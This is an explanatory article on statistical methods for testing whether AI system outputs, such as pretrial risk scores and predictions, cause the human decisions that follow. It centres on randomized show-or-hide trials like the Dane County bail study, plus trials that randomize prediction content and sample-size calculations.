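# Testing whether an AI system's outputs cause the human decisions that follow them

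## What it means for an output to influence a decision

People now make many consequential decisions after seeing an AI system's output, which may be a score, a recommendation, an alert, a forecast or a whole conversation. In parts of the United States, a judge reads a computed risk score before setting bail. Doctors use decision-support software, and hiring managers see automated assessments of applicants. Each decision settles one case, meaning one defendant, one patient or one application. Research on risk scores in the courts has mostly concerned their accuracy and fairness. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, noted that few studies had examined how the scores affect judges' decisions.

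An output influences a decision only if the decision would have been different without it. Agreement between the two is not enough to establish influence. A judge may usually decide as a score recommends, but she also reads a police officer's account of the arrest and hears from the lawyers, and she might have reached the same decisions from those alone.

Statisticians define this influence by comparing two potential decisions in the same case. D(1) is the decision the judge would make if the court showed her the output, and D(0) is the decision she would make if the court hid it. The output influences the decision when the two differ, and the effect is D(1) − D(0). If 1 stands for detaining the defendant and 0 for releasing him, the effect is 1 when the judge would detain him only if shown the output, −1 when she would detain him only if not shown it, and 0 when she would make the same decision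 either way. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, use the term "potential decisions" for choices such as hiring.

No one can observe both the decision the judge makes after seeing the score and the decision she would have made without it. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it.

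One way to test whether a score influences a judge's decision is to ask her for a decision without the score, then show her the score and ask again. People reason the same way when they flick a light switch off and on and conclude that it controls the light. The method assumes that the judge's unaided decision does not depend on when she makes it, and that making it does not change how she responds to the score. The second assumption is doubtful for people, who may stick to an answer they have just given.

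Holland's other approach estimates an average effect rather than the effect in a single case. The average effect is the mean of D(1) − D(0) over a set of cases, which equals the mean of D(1) minus the mean of D(0). This makes experiments possible because the two means can be estimated from different cases. If chance alone determines which cases get the output, the average decision in those cases estimates the mean of D(1), and the average decision in the other cases estimates the mean of D(0). The calculation assumes no spillover, meaning that showing the output in one case does not alter the decision in another.

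### Agreement and influence

Suppose a court computes a risk score for every defendant but shows it to the judge in only a random half of the cases. In the other half, nobody sees the score until the study ends. This is called silent running, and it lets researchers measure how often the judge's decisions match scores she hasn't seen. If her decisions match the score in 85% of cases whether or not she sees it, then showing it had no average effect on agreement.

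In a second court, the judge agrees with the score in 85% of cases where it is shown and 75% of cases where it is hidden, so showing it raises agreement by 10 percentage points. An observer with records of only the shown cases would find 85% agreement in both courts and could not tell them apart. Agreement in hidden cases can also be high in real courts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge agreed with roughly 70% of the hidden recommendations, and the gap between shown and hidden cases was about 5.6 points.

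The 10 points are a share of all cases, including the 75 in 100 where the judge in the second court would have agreed with the score unaided. The score could have brought her into agreement only in the other 25. If it did so in 10 of them, and never led her to disagree where she would otherwise have agreed, she followed it in 40% of the cases where it differed from her own view, although she agreed with it in 85% of all cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a decision-maker goes with the AI recommendation, given that it differs from the human one, and leaves it undefined where the two coincide. The definitions in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) have the same restriction and also require a baseline of decisions made without AI advice.

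Such a baseline can stand in for first opinions that a study did not collect. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats the share of an unadvised group that disagreed with the AI recommendation in a case as the room for change, and compares it with the actual difference between the advised and unadvised groups. Where the advised group agreed with the recommendation less often than the unadvised group, the acceptance rate is set to zero. This is reasonable for measuring acceptance but not influence, because an output that pushes people away from its recommendation has still affected their decisions. The rule probably also inflates the average acceptance rate, because even if the advice had no effect, chance differences between the groups would produce some positive rates and no negative ones to offset them.

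### The choice of comparison

Holland wrote that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause." The question of whether an output influenced a decision is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what would have taken the output's place.

The alternative to an output may be no output or a different output from the same system. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish these by using three conditions: a recommendation to act, a recommendation not to act, and no recommendation. Each case therefore has three potential decisions, one for each condition. Consider a manager who would hire an applicant with no recommendation or with a recommendation to hire, but would reject her with a recommendation to reject. The recommendation to hire changes the manager's decision relative to a recommendation to reject, but not relative to no recommendation.

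Changing a tool's recommendation can change individual decisions even when introducing the tool has little net effect on decisions overall. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk assessments when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants who scored just low enough to get a recommendation against prison or jail with defendants who scored just too high for one. The first group was 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentencing before and after the tool was introduced, using offenders the policy did not cover as a comparison group, and found a net effect on incarceration of approximately zero.

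Advice from another source might also have the same effect as the AI system's output. A clerk's one-page summary of a criminal record might move a judge as much as a computed score does, and comparing cases where the score was shown with cases where it was hidden cannot rule this out. In the Dane County trial, the judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them, so any effect is that of the whole printout. To attribute an effect to the AI system in particular, a study needs an extra condition in which the decision-maker gets comparable help from another source. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their method extends to more than two conditions, including rival AI systems.

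### The decision and what follows from it

A judge who sets bail cares whether the arrestee returns to court and whether he commits a new crime. Imai and colleagues call the decision D and this later behavior Y, and they assume that the score can affect Y only through D. This is plausible if the arrestee does not know whether the judge saw a score. Under this assumption, an output that changes no decision changes no outcome. But an output can change a decision without changing the outcome, as when the judge releases someone who would have stayed out of trouble in any event. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for defendants with low scores, but no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the published version (2024), they again report no detectable gain in public safety.

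Imai and colleagues point out that finding harsher or more lenient decisions does not show whether the decisions were better. They sort arrestees into groups. In "safe" cases the arrestee would commit no new crime whether detained or released, in "preventable" cases he would commit one only if released, and in "risky" cases he would commit one regardless. If the score causes ten extra detentions, the average effect on detention is the same whether all ten are preventable cases, and the court averts ten crimes, or all ten are safe cases, and it detains ten people needlessly.

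Researchers cannot tell which group a detained person belongs to, because nobody observes what that person would have done if released. They need either further assumptions or a study design that avoids the problem. They also have to decide how many unnecessary detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime, a judgment they cannot derive from statistics.

Outputs sometimes influence decisions without improving them. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the recommendations somewhat more often after seeing them, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone, and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16 of the articles.

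### When the average is zero

An AI system's outputs can change individual decisions even when their average effect is zero. Suppose a judge would detain 30 of 100 defendants without seeing scores. With scores, she detains ten people she would otherwise have released and releases ten she would otherwise have detained. The detention rate is still 30%, so the average effect on detention is zero, but the scores changed the decisions for 20 people.

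*A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) compares two hypotheses. The statistician Jerzy Neyman tested whether the average effect is zero, while Ronald Fisher tested the much stronger sharp null hypothesis, that the effect is zero in every single case, or D(1) = D(0) throughout. The sharp null implies a zero average, but the average can also be zero because individual effects cancel out, as they do for the 20 defendants. Similarly, in the Virginia result, sentences rose for some defendants and fell for others, with no net effect.

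Whether a researcher detects an effect can depend on what they count. If all 20 decisions moved toward the score's recommendation, agreement would rise by 20 points while the detention rate stayed the same, so a researcher who tracked agreement would detect the effect. If ten moved toward the recommendation and ten away from it, agreement would not change either. In the first court, agreement was 85% in both conditions. For a yes-or-no decision, those figures are compatible with no influence, but also with a change in as many as 30 decisions in every 100: 15 from disagreement to agreement and 15 the other way. A change that large is hard to believe, but the two percentages alone do not rule it out.

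Fisher's test starts by assuming the sharp null hypothesis, which is that the output changes none of the decisions. Under that assumption, every unobserved potential decision equals the recorded one, so the researcher can fill in the whole table of potential decisions. She then randomly reassigns the labels "shown" and "hidden" many thousands of times, recalculates the difference between the groups each time, and checks how often it is at least as large as the real difference. If this is rare, she rejects the sharp null.

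A trial that fails to reject the sharp null has not shown that the output left every decision unchanged. Ding simulated an experiment with 70 treated and 30 untreated units in which the treatment had real effects. In 62 of 1,000 random assignments, Neyman's test rejected an average effect of zero, but Fisher's test, applied to the same difference in means, did not reject the sharp null. Logically, rejecting a zero average should also mean rejecting the sharp null, because the average effect cannot differ from zero unless some individual effect does. The tests can disagree because they estimate the variability of the difference in means in different ways.

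### A series of decisions and a single decision

Everything measured so far concerns a set of cases, but people affected by a decision usually want to know about one case, such as whether the score caused a particular defendant to be jailed. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to establish general causation, that the drug can cause diabetes, and then specific causation, that it had caused theirs. The court held that general causation was open to argument only for the highest dose, and that the women in the two test cases had not established specific causation.

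When we ask whether one event caused another in a single past case, we already know that both happened. The woman took the drug and developed diabetes, but we don't know whether the drug caused the diabetes, and no further observation of her will tell us. The same is true of a judge's decision. In the second court, the judge agreed with the score in 85% of cases when she saw it and 75% when she didn't. In any one case where she saw the score and agreed with it, she may have agreed because of the score, or she may have been going to agree anyway, as she would have in many of these cases. The trial shows that the scores changed some of her decisions, but not which ones. For a single decision, it can support at most a statement of how likely it is that the score caused her to agree, which is known as the probability of causation.

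### Four methods and four disputes

Researchers disagree about which of four methods best tests for influence. The first is to hide the output in randomly selected cases. The second is to show an output every time but randomly change what it says, which measures the effect of its content. The third, for researchers who cannot intervene, is to look in existing records for variation that arose for unrelated reasons, such as a cutoff in a score. The fourth is to predict what would have happened if nobody had read the output.

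Defenders of these methods disagree about whether repeated exposure changes how people decide. A judge who has seen a hundred scores, for example, might decide differently than she once did even when the next score is hidden. Defenders also disagree about whether experiments with recruited participants predict what happens in deployment, and about how much a trial can show about a single decision within it. The last dispute concerns decisions that happen only once, such as a government's response to a particular crisis, where there is no series of comparable decisions to study.

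## Randomly showing or hiding the output

The most direct test of influence is to toss a coin for each case, show the judge the output only if the coin lands heads, and compare the judge's decisions in the two groups of cases.

Randomly showing or hiding the output keeps unrecorded influences from biasing the comparison. A judge may notice a defendant's manner, or hear from the lawyer that the defendant has just started a job, and nobody writes this down. A statistical model can adjust only for what somebody recorded. If a coin toss decides whether the judge sees the score, the cases with and without it otherwise differ only by chance, and those differences shrink as cases accumulate. The researcher doesn't need a theory of how the judge thinks, because the comparison is valid even if the judge resents the score or uses it without noticing.

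Comparing decisions before and after a tool arrives is much weaker than randomizing, because other things change too. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes other changes Dane County, Wisconsin, made around the time it introduced a pretrial risk score in 2017. The year before, it had cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48. In June 2017 it stopped requiring drug tests of every released defendant, and in May 2018 it began sending text-message reminders of court dates to everyone under pretrial monitoring. A before-and-after study would have mixed the effect of the score with the effects of these reforms. In a randomized trial, the same reforms apply to the cases where the score is shown and the cases where it is hidden.

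### Running the trial

The trial begins with silent running. Staff have to store the hidden outputs where the judge cannot look them up.

Cases must be randomly assigned to have the output shown or hidden, and nobody should be able to interfere with the assignment. If a clerk knows that the output will be hidden for the next case, he might hold back a difficult defendant until the case after it, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. It is safest to assign each case only after it has entered the system.

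The judge knows whether she sees a score, but other people can be blinded. If the defendant learns that a computer rated him a high risk, he might behave differently whatever the judge decides. The people who record later arrests should also not know whether the judge saw a score, in case it affects what they look for.

The researcher then records the final decision in every case and keeps each case in its randomly assigned group, even if the judge never read the printout. Dropping cases with unread printouts would undo the randomization, since the judge may skip the printout when the case is easy. The trial therefore measures the effect of making the output available, which may be smaller than the effect of reading it.

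Suppose a court does this with 200 defendants and the coin puts 100 in each group. The judge agrees with the output in 82 of the shown cases and 70 of the hidden ones, a difference of 12 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher tests Fisher's sharp null hypothesis, which is that the output changed no decision. If that is true, the judge would have agreed in the same 152 cases however the coins had landed. A computer can therefore keep the decisions fixed, regroup the defendants with 200 new coin tosses, and recalculate the gap, repeating this many thousands of times. The gap is at least 12 points in either direction in about 5% of the repetitions, so the p-value is about 0.05.

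The repetitions should copy the procedure that the court used. If the court had fixed the groups at exactly 100 each instead of tossing a coin for every case, the p-value would be about 0.07, because fewer different gaps would be possible. The difference between 0.05 and 0.07 matters little, since either way a gap this large would be unusual, but not extremely rare, if the output had changed nothing. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the output had no influence, not the probability that the output had no influence.

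The researcher also wants to know how large the effect might be. With 100 cases in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference runs from just above zero to about 24 points. With ten times as many cases, the interval would be about a third as wide.

### Why agreement can show more than the decision rate

The researcher might have missed the system's effect if she had ignored the stored outputs and compared only how often the judge detained people. Suppose the system recommended detention for 50 of the 100 defendants in each group and release for the other 50. In the hidden group, the judge detained 35 of the 50 people recommended for detention and 15 of the 50 recommended for release. In the shown group, the judge detained 41 and 9. The judge therefore detained 50 people in each group, even though the number of decisions that agreed with the system was 70 in the hidden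 group and 82 in the shown group.

The two shifts, one toward detention and one toward release, cancel out in the detention rate. To count both as movement toward the recommendation, the researcher has to know what the system recommended in each case, including those where the output was hidden. If a system recommended detention for everybody, the agreement rate would equal the detention rate, and the stored outputs would add no information.

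A randomization test works with either measure, but the researcher should choose one before looking at the results. If she tries several and reports whichever gives the smallest p-value, she will too often find an effect where there is none.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, judicial officers called commissioners hold a short hearing soon after an arrest. The commissioner can release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. The county gave commissioners a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses the person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk of missing court dates and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a risk of violence. A fixed formula then recommends a signature bond if both scores are 4 or lower and there is no flag, and cash bail otherwise.

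Staff calculated the scores for all cases but printed them for the hearing only when the case number was even. Imai and colleagues report that one clerk gave out the numbers in sequence and that nobody else knew the pending ones, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The rule also had to work almost instantly, because confusion at a hearing could have kept someone in jail longer. With an even-odd rule, anyone in the courtroom could check whether a printout belonged there.

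Numbers issued in sequence alternate between even and odd, so assigning cases by number is not quite the same as tossing a coin for each one. A randomization test that simulates new coin tosses therefore treats the order in which cases arrived as if it were random. That seems a reasonable approximation here, and Imai and colleagues found that the two groups had similar background characteristics.

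The county started using the tool in April 2017, treated that month as a rehearsal, and ran the trial from May 2017 to the end of 2019. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of the cases, so scores he had already seen might have affected how he decided the hidden ones. The first 12 months produced 2,262 arrests. Imai and colleagues, and later Ben-Michael and colleagues, kept only each person's first arrest, which left 943 hidden cases and 948 shown ones. The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published give these results:

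| | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner set cash bail, all cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |
| Set cash bail where the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Set cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

The overall rate of cash bail rose by only 0.4 points (95% interval from about 3.5 points lower to 4.3 points higher), and Imai and colleagues concluded that the tool had little overall effect on decisions. But agreement rose by 5.6 points (interval about 1.7 to 9.5), with a p-value of about 0.006 in a randomization test.

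The middle rows of the table show why the two measures differ. Where the tool recommended cash bail, showing the printout raised the use of cash bail by about 8 points. Where it recommended a signature bond, showing the printout lowered the use of cash bail by about 3 points, though that change could be due to chance. The second group was larger, so the two shifts nearly canceled out in the average. Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when the printout was available, which an average would also hide.

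These figures come from roughly 40% of the cases in the trial. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarized the full results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* and again found modest but statistically significant shifts toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. An increase in bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. It is reassuring that the pattern held in the full trial, because researchers had also tried measures other than agreement on the early data.

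Danser and colleagues found no significant effect on what happened afterwards. New crimes followed in 28% of cases where the output was shown and 27% of cases where it was hidden. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Hanson had told the researchers in 2019 that the tool was the best he had and that it improved his decisions. When they asked what he would say if it had no effect on new crimes, missed court dates or time in jail, he replied, "I'd be astonished." People can be wrong about how much an output helps them, so it is worth running a trial as well as asking them.

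The prosecutor and the defense lawyer also received the printout, and the commissioner often asked them to refer to it, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments. Hanson said he looked mainly at the scores and the criminal history behind them and paid less attention to the recommendation, so agreement with the recommendation may understate how much the whole printout affected him.

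### Judging decisions when half the outcomes are missing

A commissioner can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only the first mistake is visible, since nobody sees what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions they want to evaluate also determine which outcomes they can observe.

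Ben-Michael and colleagues, in the 2025 *PNAS* version of their analysis, solve part of this problem by using the random assignment a second time. In a hypothetical example with 100 hidden cases and 100 shown ones, the commissioner releases 75 people on signature bonds in each group. In the hidden group, 20 of those released commit new crimes and 55 do not. In the shown group, 17 do and 58 do not, so 3 fewer releases lead to a crime.

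The other kind of mistake, needless cash bail, takes one more step to count. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people, N, who would commit no crime on a signature bond. In the hidden group, 55 of them got a signature bond, so the other N − 55 faced cash bail needlessly. In the shown group, 58 did, leaving N − 58. Nobody knows N, but it cancels when we subtract, so needless cash bail also fell by 3. In total, the output prevented six mistakes per 100 cases, although we cannot say how many mistakes either group contained.

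In general, let FP be the share of cases with needless cash bail and TN the share in which the commissioner correctly gave a signature bond. FP + TN is the share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond, and this is the same in both groups apart from chance. Therefore

FP(shown) − FP(hidden) = TN(hidden) − TN(shown),

and the records contain everything on the right-hand side.

The earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues needed a stronger assumption, which the subtraction avoids, to estimate effects separately for safe, preventable and risky cases. They assumed that the data included everything the commissioner knew that was also related to how the arrestee would behave. They doubted this because lawyers sometimes mentioned a defendant's job or family, and they checked how much their estimates would change if the assumption were false.

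We can apply it to the counts of new crimes that Imai and colleagues published. Among people in the hidden group who received a signature bond, 211 committed a new crime and 494 did not. In the shown group, 202 did and 503 did not. Mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points and needless cash bail by 0.7, so total mistakes fell by about 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 9 points fewer mistakes to 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, also found no significant change. These results are not evidence of a benefit, but the raw counts are consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

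Like the earlier analysis, this one assumes that the printout affected later behavior only through the bail decision. The report by Greiner and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. The commissioner usually mentioned the scores aloud, with the arrestee in the room. More importantly, unless he specified a level of supervision, the pretrial office used the level on the printout in shown cases and its own judgment in hidden cases. If closer supervision prevents crime, the printout could have affected later behavior through supervision as well as through the bail decision. This doesn't undermine the finding that the printout changed some bail decisions, because those decisions came first.

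Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if he would also have committed it on cash bail. They acknowledge that their method doesn't consider what would happen on cash bail. Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of arrestees in Dane County would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a stricter condition such as low cash bail. On that estimate, the other 95% would behave the same either way, so many of the cash bail decisions counted as correct prevented nothing, and even a much better tool could have prevented few crimes by changing bail decisions.

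### Comparing the commissioner with the score alone

The trial had no condition in which the tool made the decision by itself, but the stored recommendations allow a partial comparison. In 195 of the hidden cases, the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond. The records show what the defendants did next, so researchers can count how many would have been burdened needlessly if the commissioner had followed the tool's recommendation.

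In another 89 cases where the output was hidden, the tool recommended a signature bond but the commissioner set cash bail, so nobody knows what these people would have done on a signature bond. Researchers can calculate the tool's record twice, first supposing that all 89 would have committed crimes and then that none would. The true record lies between the two results, and the range is narrower when there are fewer such cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it further by combining information from the shown and hidden groups.

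They found that following the tool automatically would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the commissioner's own decisions did. The differences in mistaken releases were generally not significant. Which is better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. The commissioner alone did better if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one mistaken release. Below that ratio, they could not tell which was better, and they found no ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which the tool alone did better.

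Researchers can use the same data to assess a system that was never part of the trial, if they can compute what it would have recommended. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioner and would have produced more needless cash bail. A newer model might do better or worse, but testing it would not require another trial.

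They also looked for the kinds of case in which showing the printout helped. The best rule they found was to show it only when the violence flag was present and both scores were fairly high. This would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### Who follows a recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess use their three potential decisions to sort cases by how the decision-maker would respond. For the hiring manager, these are her decisions with a recommendation to hire, with a recommendation to reject, and with no recommendation. They can form eight patterns, which McLaughlin and Spiess group into four types. In an "ignore" case, the manager makes the same decision in all three situations. In a "comply" case she follows the recommendation, and in a "defy" case she does the opposite. In a "change" case, either recommendation reverses the decision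 she would have made without one, perhaps because getting any recommendation makes her reread the file.

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation can move a decision only toward the recommended option. This assumption, known as monotonicity, rules out the defy and change types. We can then describe each case by what the manager would decide with no recommendation and whether she would comply with one. They argue that the assumption is reasonable unless the system is badly designed or the manager has odd incentives. For instance, she would have good reason to defy a system that recommended bad candidates.

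Under this assumption, the 5.6-point rise in agreement in Dane County means that the printout changed about 5.6% of decisions, rather than being only a net figure. In the hidden group, the commissioner disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases, so he followed it in roughly 19% of the cases where it differed from what he would have decided alone. The same calculation gives about 15% where the tool recommended cash bail and 23% where it recommended a signature bond, although with this many cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

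A trial can sometimes show that monotonicity is false. If showing recommendations for cash bail had made cash bail less common in those cases, that would have meant some people were defying them. In Dane County both shifts went in the expected direction, which is consistent with monotonicity but does not prove it, because a larger number of compliant decisions could hide a few defiant ones.

McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that how someone responds to a recommendation depends on the system's whole pattern of recommendations. A recommendation to hire means little from a system that recommends everybody. If a system comments only on weak candidates, a manager who sees no comment may conclude that the candidate is strong. Random hiding avoids this last problem because the silence has nothing to do with the candidate. But it does not show what the manager would have done if her firm had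 never installed the system.

### What the trial has to randomize

Some trials randomize a whole program that includes an AI system, so they cannot isolate the effect of the system's outputs. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied one such trial at Georgia State University, which randomly assigned 520 students to an intensive advising program and 517 to ordinary advising. Advisors in the program saw an algorithm's predictions of which students were at academic risk. They also had special training, reviewed students' degree plans regularly and were expected to step in early. After six years, the graduation rate was significantly higher in the program group.

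The advisors documented their decisions unusually well. They logged 5,269 meetings and recorded what they did in each by choosing from a list of 20 actions, such as telling a student to fix a class schedule or see an instructor. But only advisors in the program kept these logs, so there are no comparable decisions from the other group. The researchers also could not obtain the algorithm's past predictions, so they could not measure agreement between predictions and decisions even within the program.

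Schechtman and colleagues therefore tested instead whether the advisors' actions were related to how students later fared, after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. They estimated that about two in three actions plausibly drew on information that the algorithm lacked, and the advisors wrote in their notes about things like money problems and career plans. This is evidence that the advisors contributed knowledge of their own, but it does not show whether the risk predictions changed what they did. To find that out, the university would have had to store the predictions, hide them from the advisors for a random half of the students in the program, and log the advisors' actions for both halves.

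### Withholding a useful output

Hiding outputs may hurt people. If a risk score helps a judge avoid jailing someone needlessly, a trial denies that help to half the defendants for the sake of research. In medicine, a patient could die because the trial hid the system's warning from the doctor.

The usual reply is that nobody knows whether the output is useful until someone tests it. People in the hidden group still get the ordinary procedure, with the same lawyers and the same evidence. The Dane County trial supports this reply. The commissioner was confident that the tool helped, but the trial found no improvement in any outcome the county hoped to improve.

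Showing an output can also make people worse off. When the Dane County tool recommended cash bail, showing the recommendation made cash bail more likely, so a defendant in that position was better off with an odd case number, which kept the recommendation hidden. The recommendations also tended to be harsher than the commissioner's own decisions. Before the trial, no one could have known whether hiding the output would deprive defendants of a benefit or spare them a harm.

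A trial can also limit how long it withholds the output. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 3, 2020, the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody. This ended the withholding after two and a half years, but before there was evidence for or against showing the assessment. The interim report appeared in August 2020, and the summary of the final report, which found no effect on later outcomes, is dated January 2024.

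The reply does not work for every output. If there is already good evidence that a warning prevents serious harm, as there might be for an alert about a fatal drug interaction, hiding it for half the patients is hard to justify, even if researchers might learn a lot about how doctors use it.

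## Randomly changing what the output says

Comparing cases where the judge sees the output with cases where it is hidden mixes two effects. The output's message can change the decision, but seeing any output might also make the judge slow down or reread the file. A researcher who thinks outputs influence people through their content will therefore want to show an output in every case and randomly vary what it says.

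Suppose a judge detains 30% of defendants when she gets no printout. In other cases, a coin toss determines what the printout recommends, and she detains 42% of the defendants it recommends detaining and 36% of those it recommends releasing. Changing the recommendation from release to detention therefore raises her detention rate by 6 percentage points. But she detains a larger share of defendants with either printout than without one, perhaps because a risk assessment of any kind makes her think about danger.

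A trial that hid real recommendations in half the cases could also find that detention rose more where the system recommended it. But the defendants a system recommends detaining differ from those it recommends releasing, so the larger rise might come from the kind of defendant rather than the message. Randomizing the content of the recommendation removes that difference between the defendants.

Randomizing the content can also miss effects. If the judge detained 39% of defendants with either recommendation, comparing the two groups would show no difference, even though the printouts had raised detention by 9 points. A trial needs all three conditions that McLaughlin and Spiess describe, including no recommendation, to separate the effect of a recommendation's content from the effect of receiving one.

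### Predictions that affect their own outcomes

Much of the work on random content comes from research on predictions. A prediction can affect the outcome it predicts, which researchers call outcome performativity. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) credits the term to the computer scientists Kim and Perdomo. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge him more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues describe school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate and give those students extra help. The student's past grades and home life stay the same, but his chance of graduating rises.

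Let x be the facts about a case, ŷ the prediction and Y the outcome, where ŷ and Y are each 0 or 1. Let p(x, ŷ) be the probability that Y = 1 in a case with facts x and prediction ŷ. Outcome performativity means that p(x, 0) and p(x, 1) differ for some x. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this definition assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. A school with a limited budget may violate this assumption, because helping one student can leave less money for others.

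Comparing outcomes between people with different predictions is not a valid test for outcome performativity, because the predictions depend on people's circumstances. A bank's model predicts default for people with low incomes and large debts, who would default more often even if the bank never used the predictions. This misleading difference is larger when the model is more accurate.

Adjusting for income and debt may not help either. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) point out in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that most models always give the same prediction for the same facts, so the bank has no applicants with identical facts but different predictions to compare. In general, the bank cannot use its records to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the facts behind it, but randomness in the predictions makes this possible.

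### Assigning predictions at random

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) turns this idea into a test. For each case, a computer picks a prediction of 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the facts. The researcher then records the outcome in a table with four cells, one for each combination of prediction and outcome. At the end, she uses a statistical test, such as the chi-squared test, to check whether outcomes differ between the cases predicted 0 and those predicted 1 by more than chance would explain. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, she concludes that the predictions affected the outcomes.

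A researcher can randomly change what the output says while collecting data, before anyone has trained or deployed a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl compare this with an earlier method based on changes in a deployed model's accuracy. In their simulations, the earlier method detected effects less reliably and needed more data, although they had to rebuild it from a written description.

The test assumes that outcomes arrive in time and are recorded correctly. It also assumes that predictions have the same effect across different kinds of case, since opposite effects could cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that, without uniform effects, their test can show that predictions affect outcomes but cannot rule out an effect.

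They simulated three kinds of effect. In the first, the outcome depends only on the prediction. In the second, a prediction pushes every case toward one outcome, but only cases near the borderline end up with a different outcome. In the third, a wrong prediction sometimes prevents the outcome that would otherwise have occurred, as when a doctor gives only palliative care to a patient whom treatment would have saved. For the second and third kinds, they added artificial effects to real datasets on subjects such as diabetes and loans, and generally tested 10% of each dataset. The test detected large effects with few cases but often missed small ones.

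In all three simulations, however, changing the prediction from 0 to 1 could move outcomes in only one direction. Individual effects could not cancel each other out, so the simulations do not show how the test performs when effects partly cancel.

### How many cases the test needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl also give a formula for the number of cases needed. Suppose each group has N cases, and the outcome occurs at a rate of α₀ with one prediction and α₁ with the other. If we put the average counts into the chi-squared test, the result is

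χ² = 2N(α₀ − α₁)² / [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²].

A result is significant at the 5% level when χ² reaches 3.841. Setting χ² to that value and solving for N gives

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

For example, suppose 30% of borrowers default after one prediction and 40% after the other. The rates add up to 0.7, so the top of the fraction is 1.4 − 0.49 = 0.91. They differ by 0.1, so the bottom is 0.02. N is therefore 3.841 × 0.91 / 0.02, or about 175 borrowers per group.

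Gower-Winter and Krempl call this the estimated minimum number of cases needed to detect the effect, but a researcher who used it would miss the effect about half the time. With 175 borrowers per group, a gap of exactly 10 points is only just significant, and chance will make the measured gap smaller than that about half the time.

Statistical power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, which here takes about 356 borrowers per group. The table gives the number of cases per group needed for 80% power at several pairs of outcome rates, calculated with the usual approximation.

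| Outcome rates | From the formula (about 50% power) | For 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 46 | 93 |
| 30% and 40% | 175 | 356 |
| 30% and 35% | 674 | 1,376 |
| 30% and 31% | 16,300 | 33,300 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases, so small effects quickly become impractical to detect.

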